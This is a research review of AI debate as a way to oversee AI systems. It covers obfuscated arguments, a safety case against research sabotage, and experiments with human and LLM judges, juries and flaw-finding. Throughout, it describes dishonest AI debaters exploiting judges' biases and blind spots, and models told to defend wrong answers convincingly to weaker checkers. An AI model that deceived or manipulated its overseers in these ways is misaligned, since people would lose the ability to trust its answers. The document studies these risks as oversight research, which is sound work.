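Chen and colleagues found a similar limit when a judge questions a single AI system about a computation that relies on human answers. Their method works if changing a small fraction of those answers wouldn't change the result, because the judge can then spot-check them. They suggest making a task more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority view. Majority voting would protect against occasional mistakes, but it wouldn't make a 1,000-step proof stable, because if 11 people judged each step, changing 6 of the 11,000 answers could still reverse the result.

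Barnes hoped for a protocol that could recognise when the debaters would be able to find a flaw if there was one, which neither of the two protocols can do. Such a protocol would reject Alice's argument but accept Bob's proof about RSA-2048, because mathematicians can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is right.

### What the UK safety case needs

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* appeared in May 2025, a month before the prover-estimator paper, whose protocol it relies on. It sets out how a company might argue that an AI system doing the company's research will not sabotage that research. One of its key assumptions is that the debate protocol avoids obfuscated arguments.

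The reasoning compares debate with a process far too large to run, in which debaters explore every argument and counterargument and simulated human judges rule on every branch. If that process would find the truth, and debate gives nearly the same answers, debate finds the truth too. Obfuscated arguments are the main threat to this comparison, because a debate that follows one branch will probably miss a flaw that exploring every branch would expose.

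The sketch therefore needs a proof that the chosen protocol gives nearly the same answers as the full process. The corrected 2025 theorem and the result of Li and colleagues are partial steps towards such a proof for stable arguments. The sketch also needs evidence that small errors would not change the full process's answers, but Buhl and colleagues left the space for this evidence blank because they weren't sure how to support the claim. The later theorems don't supply this evidence, since they show what follows from stability, not which research questions have it. Buhl and colleagues note that instability makes the protocol less useful but not unsafe, because the protocol gives no answer in such cases. A company would still need another way to supervise its system on those questions.

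Other gaps would remain even if every argument were stable. Prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination, so Alice could use a word such as "displacement" in different senses in different subclaims. Human judges may also make systematic mistakes. One reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post imagined people who always find cheerful claims more probable than gloomy ones. Alice could steer the debate towards claims that people misjudge, and Bob would lose whether he predicted the truth or the judge's mistake. Irving agreed that such biases are a big issue, and AISI considers it an open problem whether Bob could block questions that exploit them. Buhl and colleagues concluded that nobody could yet use their sketch to make a strong case that a system is safe.

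### No tests with human judges

No published experiment appears to have tested prover-estimator debate or the October 2026 protocol with human judges. The closest is *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), which trained small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to play the prover and the estimator in debates about long reading passages. It used larger models, rather than people, to judge the final claims.

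The training failed. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, the prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims were mostly unrelated to the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models learn from this kind of training, and argue that it isn't simply a matter of scale. Their experiment can't establish this because it used small models, short debates and noisy verdicts, and a prover that can't break down a claim sensibly doesn't show what a capable one would learn. They also didn't measure obfuscation. The result is better evidence that the protocol is hard to implement than that its incentives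 are wrong.

Larger experiments, such as the debate training by Kenton and colleagues, have used other kinds of debate. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people read three rounds of ordinary argument. The debaters gave no probabilities for subclaims and were not allowed to concede. In 2025, Irving judged that the experiments since 2020 had been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments, and hoped for more studies with people and for datasets designed to probe the problem.

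Barnes wanted such studies to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and to test whether those judges reach the correct answer very reliably. Most experiments test only whether debate beats some baseline by a statistically significant margin, which calls for many cheap, shallow debates.

Pfau proposed a debate about whether a particular textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters can see the book. A dishonest debater could offer a valid proof that isn't the one in the book, so checking the proof's steps wouldn't settle the question. The honest debater would have to explain why one proof is more natural than another, which takes the kind of expert knowledge that is hardest to break into steps.

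## Controlled experiments: how well human judges decide whole debates

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate helps people who already have an opinion about the question. They chose ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and 3D-printed organs, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, one true and one false. One pair was about whether the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, produced a record 59 megajoules of energy or never generated any plasma. No domain expert checked the statements.

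Each participant first chose between two general beliefs about the topic, such as whether anyone had achieved controlled fusion on Earth. They then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Next they read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each took three turns of up to 100 words, and then they chose again. The rules forbade them to look anything up.

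The experiment had 507 participants in five conditions. In the main condition, 92 people read a debate about the two statements they had just chosen between. Another 80 took part in consultancy, the usual baseline, in which the judge questions a single adviser who may be defending the wrong answer.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Right beforehand | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
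| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right afterwards | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Average confidence | 58, then 68 | 57, then 73 |

Consultancy, in which people heard from a single adviser, changed more people's answers than debate did, but it was about as likely to turn a right answer wrong as a wrong answer right. After consultancy, 41% of the people who started with the wrong answer corrected it, and 44% of those who started with the right answer gave it up. After debate, the figures were 35% and 11%. Consultancy also raised people's confidence more than debate did, although it left them no more accurate.

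Even after a debate, these judges were not very good at the task. With 92 people, the 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%, so they may have done no better than guessing. Their improvement was statistically significant (p = .028), but they started below 50%. The samples are also too small to establish that the final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy is real. The evidence that debate helped comes mainly from the direction in which people changed their minds.

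Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions. They had 89 other people read a debate about one statement and then answer a question about another statement on the same topic. For example, after a debate about American policy on supersonic airliners, the question might be whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the first question, but the 58.4% did not differ significantly from guessing (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). It was close to the 57.6% in the main condition, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13 points, so the benefit could have been much smaller or larger than in that condition.

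In the debate about supersonic airliners, the decisive point was clearly whether they existed. One debater argued that Concorde had carried passengers since 1976 and that an American ban had kept it off profitable routes. The other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't really exist. A judge who remembered Concorde could settle this at once. But the researchers recorded only the judges' choices and confidence, so there is no way to tell how many decided on this point and how many preferred the first debater's tone.

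### Stories that the judge cannot read

Earlier experiments gave the debaters an advantage by letting them read a story that the judge could not see. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The judge saw only the question, two possible answers and what the debaters wrote. Researchers knew the correct answer, and the judge was unlikely to know it already. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates.

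In the first attempts, in 2022, Parrish and colleagues tried debates of one turn and then of two turns. Neither helped people answer hard questions from QuALITY. Carro and colleagues describe these as short debates without full access to the relevant information.

Michael and colleagues then let debates run for as long as the judge wanted. They recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to serve as both debaters and judges. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters quoted from the story. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = .04). Debates were also shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0, and judges saw less of the story in them (3.5% against 5.8%).

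A verified quotation can settle a dispute, as in this invented example. Suppose the question is why a captain abandoned a mission. Alice says the ship had run out of fuel, and Bob says the captain was afraid of the crew. If neither could quote the story, Alice could invent a scene in which the engines stopped, and the judge would have only Bob's word that no such scene existed. But if Bob can quote "The tanks were still half full", and the software marks the quotation as genuine, Alice has to accept that the story contains it.

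Alice can still dispute what the sentence shows. For example, if the captain was reading a broken gauge, she can quote the passage that reveals this. In formal argumentation terms, she can no longer undermine Bob's premise, but she can undercut his inference from it. The dispute is now about what two short passages mean, and the judge can read both.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) measured how much the quotations mattered to an LLM judge. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was most accurate when the debaters could present only quotations, less accurate when they could add arguments, and least accurate when they had arguments but no quotations. The debaters' own words therefore helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. The researchers did not repeat this comparison with people, but they warn that without verified evidence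 a dishonest debater could invent an alternative story. Many questions that people might want debated have no text that both sides must accept.

### Why judges chose the wrong answer

Michael and colleagues read every session in which the judge was wrong and labelled the causes. Their percentages correspond to about 24 debates and 25 consultancies, and a session could have several causes.

| Problem | Debates | Consultancies |
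|---|---|---|
| The honest debater or adviser left out important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| The dishonest side played on a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| The judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| The judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest adviser | – | 52% |

The first two problems call for different remedies. A better judge may not help if the honest debater never presents the evidence that would settle the question, and stronger debaters may not help if the judge overlooks evidence that was presented. In roughly nine of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge missed a clear argument, so even educated, motivated judges sometimes failed to find the decisive point in a short transcript.

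This analysis covers only the wrong verdicts. The judges of the other 130 debates chose correctly, but nobody checked whether they had noticed the argument that should have decided each debate. Some may have missed it too and chosen correctly by luck.

The experiment does show when judges changed their minds, because they stated a probability after every round. Their score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

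where *p* is the probability they finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. One who is 95% confident scores about −0.07 if right and −4.3 if wrong, before any deduction for extra rounds. On average, judges scored −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. The consultancy judges would have scored better by saying 50% at the start and going home, although they chose the right answer 74% of the time, because a few confident mistakes cost them so much.

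A jump in a judge's probability shows which round mattered, but each debater could have made several points in that round. To find out which point changed the judge's estimate, researchers would have to ask the judge or show the statements one at a time.

The judges also had different instructions from those at OpenAI, who were told to look for a lie. Michael and colleagues asked them only to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct. They did this because honest debaters make mistakes, and in at least one debate the honest debater lied, believing it would help. Judges still tended to turn strongly against anyone they caught in an obvious lie. This usually favours the truth, but it can lead a judge to reject a correct answer over a false statement that has little to do with it.

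### Stronger debaters and more questions

Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models and kept the hidden stories and verified quotations. For each speech, the strongest debater wrote 16 versions and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and 78% with consultancy. People in a separate condition who saw only the question and answers reached 60%.

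In tests with LLM judges, as debaters became better at winning, they improved more when defending correct answers than wrong ones, and the judges became more accurate. In consultancies, more persuasive advisers made judges less accurate. Michael and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared GPT-4 with their human debaters. Judges' accuracy in debate was 78% with AI debaters and 84% with human ones, while in consultancy it was 80% with AI advisers and 74% with human ones. These differences were not statistically significant, however, and GPT-4 was a worse liar than the humans, so judges caught it easily.

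Khan and colleagues optimised their debaters by choosing the best of 16 speeches. This is much weaker than training them against the judges over many rounds, and it might not find the rare argument that reliably fools people. The result also comes from a setting in which a dishonest debater cannot fake a quotation.

Letting human judges question the debaters did not improve the judges' accuracy. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since a judge who can ask questions can direct the debate towards whatever is unclear. Judges may not know which question to ask, a problem Barnes had already raised. Or their accuracy may already have been too high for questions to help much. People with access to the whole story answer about 89% of hard QuALITY questions correctly, and probably more of the unambiguous ones selected for this experiment.

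Khan and colleagues also read the transcripts and the judges' explanations for every wrong verdict. In debates, judges most often erred because the honest debater argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. As in the earlier experiment, they did not establish how judges had reached the correct verdicts. They point out that the original proposal asks the judge to check only one part of a debate, whereas their judges considered whole transcripts.

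Any of several differences between the two experiments could explain much of the gap between 88% and 57.6%, so the gap doesn't show that newer debaters are worse for human judges. Khan and colleagues trained their judges for weeks and kept 21 of the original 30, while each participant in the experiment by Carro and colleagues judged one debate. Khan's judges could rely on verified quotations and had no opinions about the stories, whereas Carro's participants had to take the debaters' facts on trust, and about half of them started with a false belief about the topic.

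### People and language models as judges

In the hidden-story experiments, people judged debates better than LLMs did. In Khan and colleagues' study, the best LLM judge was 76% accurate with debate, against 88% for people, and 54% accurate with consultancy, against 78% for people. LLM judges favoured longer arguments and sometimes accepted quotations that the software had marked as unverified, despite instructions to ignore them. They were also overconfident, whereas people were somewhat underconfident. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, an LLM judge sometimes reversed its verdict but remained more than 98% confident.

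Carro and colleagues found that debate gave most of their LLM judges little help. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also told some models to adopt a true or false general belief, to imitate the mix of opinions among people. Debate then pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the belief it was given, but Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1%.

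The paper's title contrasts people who correct their judgments with weaker models that do not. The average changes fit this contrast, but several of the models were far more accurate than people at the end, probably because their training data already contained the facts. A company that wanted correct labels for these questions would do better with GPT-5.2 as the judge (90.4% accurate) than with a layperson (57.6%). The change in accuracy matters more for the questions debate is meant for, which no judge can answer beforehand.

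Prior knowledge may also explain why LLM judges gained more from debates about hidden stories, where the debaters supplied facts the judge could not have known. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had found that when the debaters had no hidden text, debate offered LLM judges little over answering directly. It could reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them. The code and logic debates in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also had no hidden text, and they helped only some of the judges.

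Carro and colleagues suggest on this basis that debate works best when the gap between judge and debaters is neither very small nor very large. Their human judges don't fit this explanation well, because they presumably faced one of the largest gaps and still benefited from debate. The researchers call the explanation tentative and note that people and language models differ in more than capability.

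### Judges who already believe the wrong answer

In Carro and colleagues' debates, people who began with a false general belief improved more than those who began with the true one. Among the 45 with the false belief, the number who chose the right specific statement rose from 9 (20%) before the debate to 20 (44%) after it. Among the 47 with the true belief, it rose from 29 (62%) to 33 (70%). Debate narrowed the gap between the groups from 42 percentage points to 26. But most people who began with the false belief still chose the wrong answer, and neither group's improvement was statistically significant on its own.

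In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) compared debate with consultancy, using judges with opposing views about COVID-19 and 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. According to Carro and colleagues, people in that study also became more accurate after debate, though they started out more accurate and improved less. They had lived through the pandemic and probably had firmer opinions about it than about fusion reactors, which may have made them harder to persuade. Each study scored whether people judged a claim correctly, so the scores don't show which argument persuaded them.

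A debater may also exploit weaknesses unrelated to the judge's opinions. Liu and colleagues tried to keep the evidence fixed while changing how one side presented it. In their detective-story debates, language models argued about which of two suspects had committed a minor crime, and the human judges never saw the original story. In most debates, one side used one of four techniques: speaking at greater length, using technical jargon, relying on a logical fallacy, or organising its later arguments around facts from its opening speech.

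The evidence was not quite constant, since the longer speeches contained an extra supporting reason. The researchers also screened the debates with six language models, so the experiment tests only versions that had already moved at least one model's verdict in the intended direction.

On average, the techniques moved people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. No single technique had a statistically significant effect. The average also hides an odd pattern:

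| Who used a technique | People | Chose the first speaker's suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 72 | 71% |
| First speaker | 148 | 67% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 50% |

Compared with the plain debates, the techniques helped the second speaker but not the first. Few people read the plain debates, so the difference between 71% and 67% may be due to chance, but the evidence that rhetoric helps either side equally is weaker than it looks from the average.

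Even without the techniques, people did no better than chance, picking the real culprit in about 37 of the 72 plain debates. The researchers had deliberately made the task hard by choosing the innocent suspect whom earlier readers of the story most often thought guilty. Both debaters also had to stick to the facts of the story, so judges could not identify the culprit just by catching an invented claim.

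Speaking order seemed to matter more than rhetoric. Across all the debates, people were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the handwritten-digit experiment, by contrast, second speakers had the advantage. However, the difference here might come from the stories themselves. There were only four, and the honest side spoke first in every debate about two of them and second in every debate about the other two.

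Recognising the rhetoric did not help people find the culprit. About 30% of those who read a manipulated debate correctly identified which side was using a technique. They sided with that speaker less often than other people did (48% against 63%), but they identified the culprit about as often (52% against 51%). The honest side used the techniques in half the debates, so distrusting whoever used them did not make people more accurate.

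This experiment comes closer than most to recording why people decided as they did. After deciding, 242 participants explained their choice in their own words, and two researchers sorted the explanations by the main kind of reason. Of the people who relied on physical evidence, 77% were right, compared with 46% of the others. That might be because physical evidence is more reliable, or because it happened to point to the culprit in these stories. The categories don't identify the decisive point, because "physical evidence" could refer to any of several statements in a transcript. People may also give a reason that they thought of only after making up their minds.

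Keeping only judges' confident verdicts can raise accuracy, but it does not always make the verdicts reliable. In the static debates of Khan and colleagues, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Carro and colleagues also found that accuracy rose with confidence, from 61.3% among all the verdicts in a pooled sample to 74.0% among those with a confidence of at least 75. But the most confident judges of the detective stories, who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7, were right less than half the time. Filtering by confidence may work well when judges can check the evidence but poorly when a wrong answer has been chosen for its plausibility.

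### Whether a jury would do better

If different judges make different mistakes, a vote could remove many of them. Suppose each of three judges has a probability *p* of being right, independently of the others. The majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

This is about 65% if *p* is 60% and about 35% if *p* is 40%, so voting lowers accuracy when most judges are likely to be wrong about the question.

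*Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) applies this concern to recursive debates. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the paper, a dishonest debater can win by exploiting judges' systematic errors, and a diverse jury may reduce the risk. Adding judges with the same bias would not help.

The benefit could be large in the earlier example of a computation with a million steps. If a judge reliably misjudges one step in 10,000, a dishonest debater has about 100 steps to choose from. With three jurors whose blind spots are unrelated, the chance that at least two misjudge a given step is about 3 in 100 million, so the chance that the computation contains any such step is only about 3%. If all three jurors share the same blind spots, the debater still has about 100 steps to choose from.

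Carro and colleagues tested voting by forming 72 panels of three from people who had read the same debate separately. The majority verdict was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure for human judges in the study. Both improvements were statistically significant.

These tests compare panels before and after a debate, so they do not show that a panel beats a single judge. Individuals in the pooled sample were right 61.3% of the time. Simple voting raised this by about one percentage point, and weighting votes by confidence raised it by about four. The difference between the two voting methods comes from only two of the 72 panels.

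The results fit the warning about shared errors. In half the panels, most members started with the true general belief, and a simple vote after the debate gave the right answer 83% of the time. In the other half, most started with the false belief, and the vote was right 42% of the time. A company could not rely on a vote to correct a misconception that all its judges share.

Discussion helped less than voting. In one condition, 127 people read a debate and then talked about it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, each person discussed the debate with two language models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

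The researchers could vary the make-up of LLM panels more freely. The accuracy of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with different assigned beliefs fell from 50.9% to 48.1% after discussion, while that of seven judges drawn from several models and given different personal backgrounds rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. A judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one in the panels of identical models, but the reverse was true in the mixed panels. These results support using diverse panels, but the researchers changed the models and the backgrounds together, so either could be responsible. Forcing three identical judges to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

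These experiments don't test the most serious form of the problem, in which a debater trained against a particular jury has a strong incentive to look for a claim that most of the jury would get wrong. The debaters had fixed statements to defend and didn't know what the judges believed, so they could not look for such a claim.

A jury can also reach a majority verdict without a majority accepting any one reason for it. Two of three jurors may vote for Alice, each because of a different claim that the other two jurors reject. To detect this, researchers would have to ask jurors to vote on the disputed claims as well as on the winner.

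## Controlled experiments: finding and checking a single disputed claim

Few experiments check whether judges who reject a flawed solution have found its real flaw. To make this easier to measure, *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collects solutions to hard questions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban (an invented language), with experts' notes on where the flawed ones go wrong.

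Finding a flaw can be much harder than checking one. In one puzzle, the player must make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once. Jiang and colleagues print a debate in which one debater multiplies 3 by 7 and adds 3. The arithmetic is right, and a reader could easily miss the flaw until the other debater points out that this uses only three of the four numbers, which the judge can check by counting.

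### Finding a flaw, alone and with help

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find faults in short summaries of longer texts. Some summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers had recorded the flaw they hid in each one. The readers had the original text and as much time as they wanted, but they found the hidden flaw only 27% of the time. When they could also see up to eight critiques by a language model, they found it 45% of the time.

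The model's critiques helped a lot, but people still missed more than half of the hidden flaws. The model may never have mentioned some of these flaws. Saunders and colleagues found signs that their models could sometimes tell that an answer was poor without explaining why, as can happen to an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument.

People also missed most problems of this kind in computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and had other contractors review the programs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, could run the code, and typically spent about fifty minutes on each program. Language models still caught substantially more of the bugs. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to people writing shorter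 reviews, and less to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

The models in both experiments are several generations old, and current ones should make better critics, but there is less reason to expect that people have improved. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who reviewed step-by-step logs of an AI agent's work missed small errors with large effects. A new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

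A judge can also look for a flaw by asking questions. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had 192 people discuss four difficult questions each with a language model. The model's initial answer was wrong on exactly one of each person's four questions, so there were 192 mistakes to catch. People ended up with the right answer in 72 of these cases, and the researchers read the conversations to find out why:

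| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| The person drew contradictions out of the model, or pieced the answer together from its replies | 40 |
| The model argued for the correct answer during the conversation | 20 |
| The person learned nothing useful | 6 |
| The person apparently chose the opposite of the answer they intended | 4 |
| The person already knew the answer or looked it up | 2 |

So in about 21% of cases (40 of 192), people overcame the model's mistake by questioning it, although they answered correctly in 37.5%. Recording only their answers would have made the questioning look almost twice as effective as it was.

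Half of these people had first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. They did better than the others when the model's initial answer was wrong. Overall, they were 73% accurate, against 69% for those who had not read the arguments, but the difference was not significant. The model alone was 75% accurate.

### Telling real flaws from false accusations

Critics also report flaws that don't exist. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI system that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. Experts examined 316 of its allegations about 60 papers and confirmed 263. The other 53, about one in six, average nearly one per paper. The judge of an AI debate may be less able than these experts to tell real mistakes from false ones.

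Saunders and colleagues checked whether help from a model led people to make more false accusations. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 73% of the critiques written alone to be valid, and 71% of those written with help. The share hardly changed, but people with help wrote more critiques. These percentages imply that the average number of invalid critiques per summary rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, while the number of valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

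This does not measure how often people believed a false critique, because that also depends on how many false critiques they saw. Every summary in this test also had a real flaw, so nobody could wrongly reject a flawless one. A dishonest debater would want a judge to make that mistake when the opponent's answer is correct.

The code reviewers had to sort real bugs from invented ones. In one condition, McAleese and colleagues gave them the model's comments as a first draft. The reviewers often deleted comments and less often added new ones. Reviewers working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones. People can therefore filter out some false bug reports when they can run the code and have nearly an hour for the task.

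Judges who see only a small part of an argument may do worse. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw a single step. The judges flagged some of the invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. These experiments suggest that a single step is sometimes hard to judge, contrary to the hope behind recursion.

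In a second study, Recchia and colleagues tested whether it helps to tell people what to check. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each, along with answers from GPT-4 that were right 75% of the time. The freelancers had about 20 minutes per question to research the answer online. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up. One question, for example, asked for the better Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral. The two options differed in a single word, and the list suggested looking up both words.

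The lists did not help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Ten more people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would help a layperson, although at least one seemed useful whenever GPT-4's answer was wrong. The result is weak evidence against pointing to a single flaw, because the useful suggestion was mixed in with several others.

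The freelancers' research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, even in the group that could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have become more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any of its claims. If so, a debate judge could confirm ten true statements by a dishonest debater and become more convinced without checking the one false statement that the decision depends on.

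### Asking the AI systems to find the crux

Jiang and colleagues had AI systems look for the source of their own disagreement. Their protocol, "disagreement resolution", draws on techniques from human mediation:

1. Two AI advisers answer a multiple-choice question separately and explain their reasoning. The experiment used only questions on which they disagreed and one of them was right.
2. Each adviser reads the other's reasoning, lists every specific conflict between them, and says who has the stronger argument on each.
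3. Each adviser keeps its answer or adopts the other's, rewrites its reasoning and states how confident it is.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree, up to a limit of five turns.
5. The judge reads their final answers and reasoning and makes a decision. If the advisers agree, the judge may still overrule them.

The main experiment used two small LLM judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, and 620 disagreements about expert-level questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. No people served as judges. In ordinary debate, each adviser had to defend its initial answer for all five turns.

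| Method | Judges' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No advisers | 19.6% |
| Ordinary debate | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who do not see each other's arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question set. But a judge could have scored 64.6% by always believing the stronger adviser in each pair, so Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on questions where each adviser was right about half the time. Disagreement resolution still did better, averaging about 59% compared with about 42% for debate. Its advantage therefore does not come only from one adviser being stronger.

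The results provide very little evidence about whether a judge can check a crux, because the judge rarely had to check one. In the 619 completed cases that GPT-4o-mini judged, the advisers ended in agreement 607 times, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of those. Its accuracy implies that at least 215 of the accepted answers were wrong. Its instructions were to look for gaps and inconsistencies in the advisers' reasoning, not to rule on the point that had divided them.

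Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an "agreement trap". They assume the advisers are generally honest and acknowledge that the method is vulnerable otherwise. Disagreement resolution also seems to suit weak judges best. In a comparison that included GPT-4 as a stronger judge, the weakest judges did 6.3 percentage points better with it than with debate, while the two stronger groups did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse.

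### How two kinds of error add up

In Zhang and colleagues' model of a person questioning a single AI system, the claim stays fixed, and the person rejects it as soon as one check fails. Two rates determine how often a false claim gets through:

- *q* is the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly.
- *c* is the lowest probability that the person carries out a check correctly, so mistakes happen at a rate of at most 1 − *c*.

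The person catches a false claim if they carry out the check correctly and the check exposes the problem. In the worst case, every check that goes wrong lets the claim pass. The probability that a false claim passes one check is therefore at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*),

and the probability that it passes *n* checks is at most this number to the power *n*. A true claim can fail whenever the person makes a mistake. If the AI system always supplies adequate evidence, the claim passes all *n* checks with probability at least *cⁿ*.

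Suppose *q* is 20%. The table compares a person who carries out 90% of checks correctly with one who manages 99%.

| Checks | False claims accepted, at most (*c* = 90%) | True claims rejected, at most (*c* = 90%) | False claims accepted, at most (*c* = 99%) | True claims rejected, at most (*c* = 99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 10% | 21% | 1% |
| 2 | 7.8% | 19% | 4.3% | 2% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 27% | 0.9% | 3% |
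| 5 | 0.2% | 41% | 0.04% | 5% |

Some true claims are also rejected because the AI system fails to supply adequate evidence. If it succeeds only 95% of the time, the upper limit on the share of true claims rejected after three checks rises from 27% to 37% for the less reliable person.

Zhang and colleagues also consider an organiser checking that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The schedule has to meet 100 requirements, and each check tests one at random. If only one requirement fails, a random check has a 99% chance of missing it. An organiser who carries out 90% of checks correctly would need 332 checks to bring the upper limit on the chance of false acceptance below 5%, and would almost certainly make a mistake in at least one of them.

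An opponent who knew about the conflict could spare the organiser nearly all of this work by pointing out, for example, that Lee is giving a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sitting on a panel from 10:15. The organiser would then only have to compare two entries, and would miss the conflict at most 10% of the time. It would take 255 random checks to reach the same limit. Zhang and colleagues' model has no opponent, so this comparison extends their argument.

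The organiser can also make the opposite mistake and accept a false accusation. If the schedule is sound and an opponent alleges ten conflicts, an organiser who misjudges one allegation in ten has a 65% chance of accepting at least one. With a single allegation, the chance is 10%. This is a reason to make each debater commit to one alleged flaw, as in the proofs where a judge needs to check only one error.

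Nobody has measured these rates for people judging AI debates. An average from an experiment would not be enough, because the guarantees require both rates to hold at every point in the conversation, even if the AI system presents its evidence in a confusing way.

Zhang and colleagues' simulations show how much the questions can matter, although language models played both roles and did not follow the model's rules for checking. On GPQA, they told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers. When they also told Sonnet that its checker was a smaller model and that its defence should be convincing, Haiku accepted 18. On the harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Sonnet was not trying to deceive, but Haiku accepted 32% of its wrong initial answers and 25% of its right ones.

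### A helper or an opponent

The critics in the experiments on summaries and code were helpers, but an opponent in a debate has to win, which changes how much the judge can infer from an objection. Suppose half of all answers are flawed, and a helper objects to 80% of the flawed ones and 20% of the sound ones. An answer the helper objects to is then 80% likely to be flawed. If an opponent has to object to every answer, the probability stays at 50% after an objection, and the judge can learn more only by examining what the opponent says.

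The critic in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* was free to agree with the proposed answer. In the three pairings where the critic helped, the share of wrong answers that the LLM judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct answers it rejected stayed roughly the same. Leaving out the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. One independent critique may therefore provide most of the benefit of a debate, at least for an LLM judge that can check the critic's claims against the code or puzzle. A reply may matter more to a judge who needs the criticism explained.

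A helper's usefulness depends on how developers reward it. McAleese and colleagues trained their critic on ratings from people who in most cases had inserted the bugs and so knew what it should find. They told the raters to favour accurate critiques and penalise trivial complaints. Even then, longer critiques tended to contain more false allegations. If a debater is rewarded only for winning, it gains from any false accusation the judge believes. The other debater has a reason to expose that accusation, whereas a helper's false accusation may go unanswered.

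Advisers can also agree too easily. Jiang and colleagues' advisers began with one right and one wrong answer, and often agreed on the wrong one. Opponents who had to keep their positions would at least have kept presenting the right answer to the judge, though the judges in that experiment often failed to choose it.

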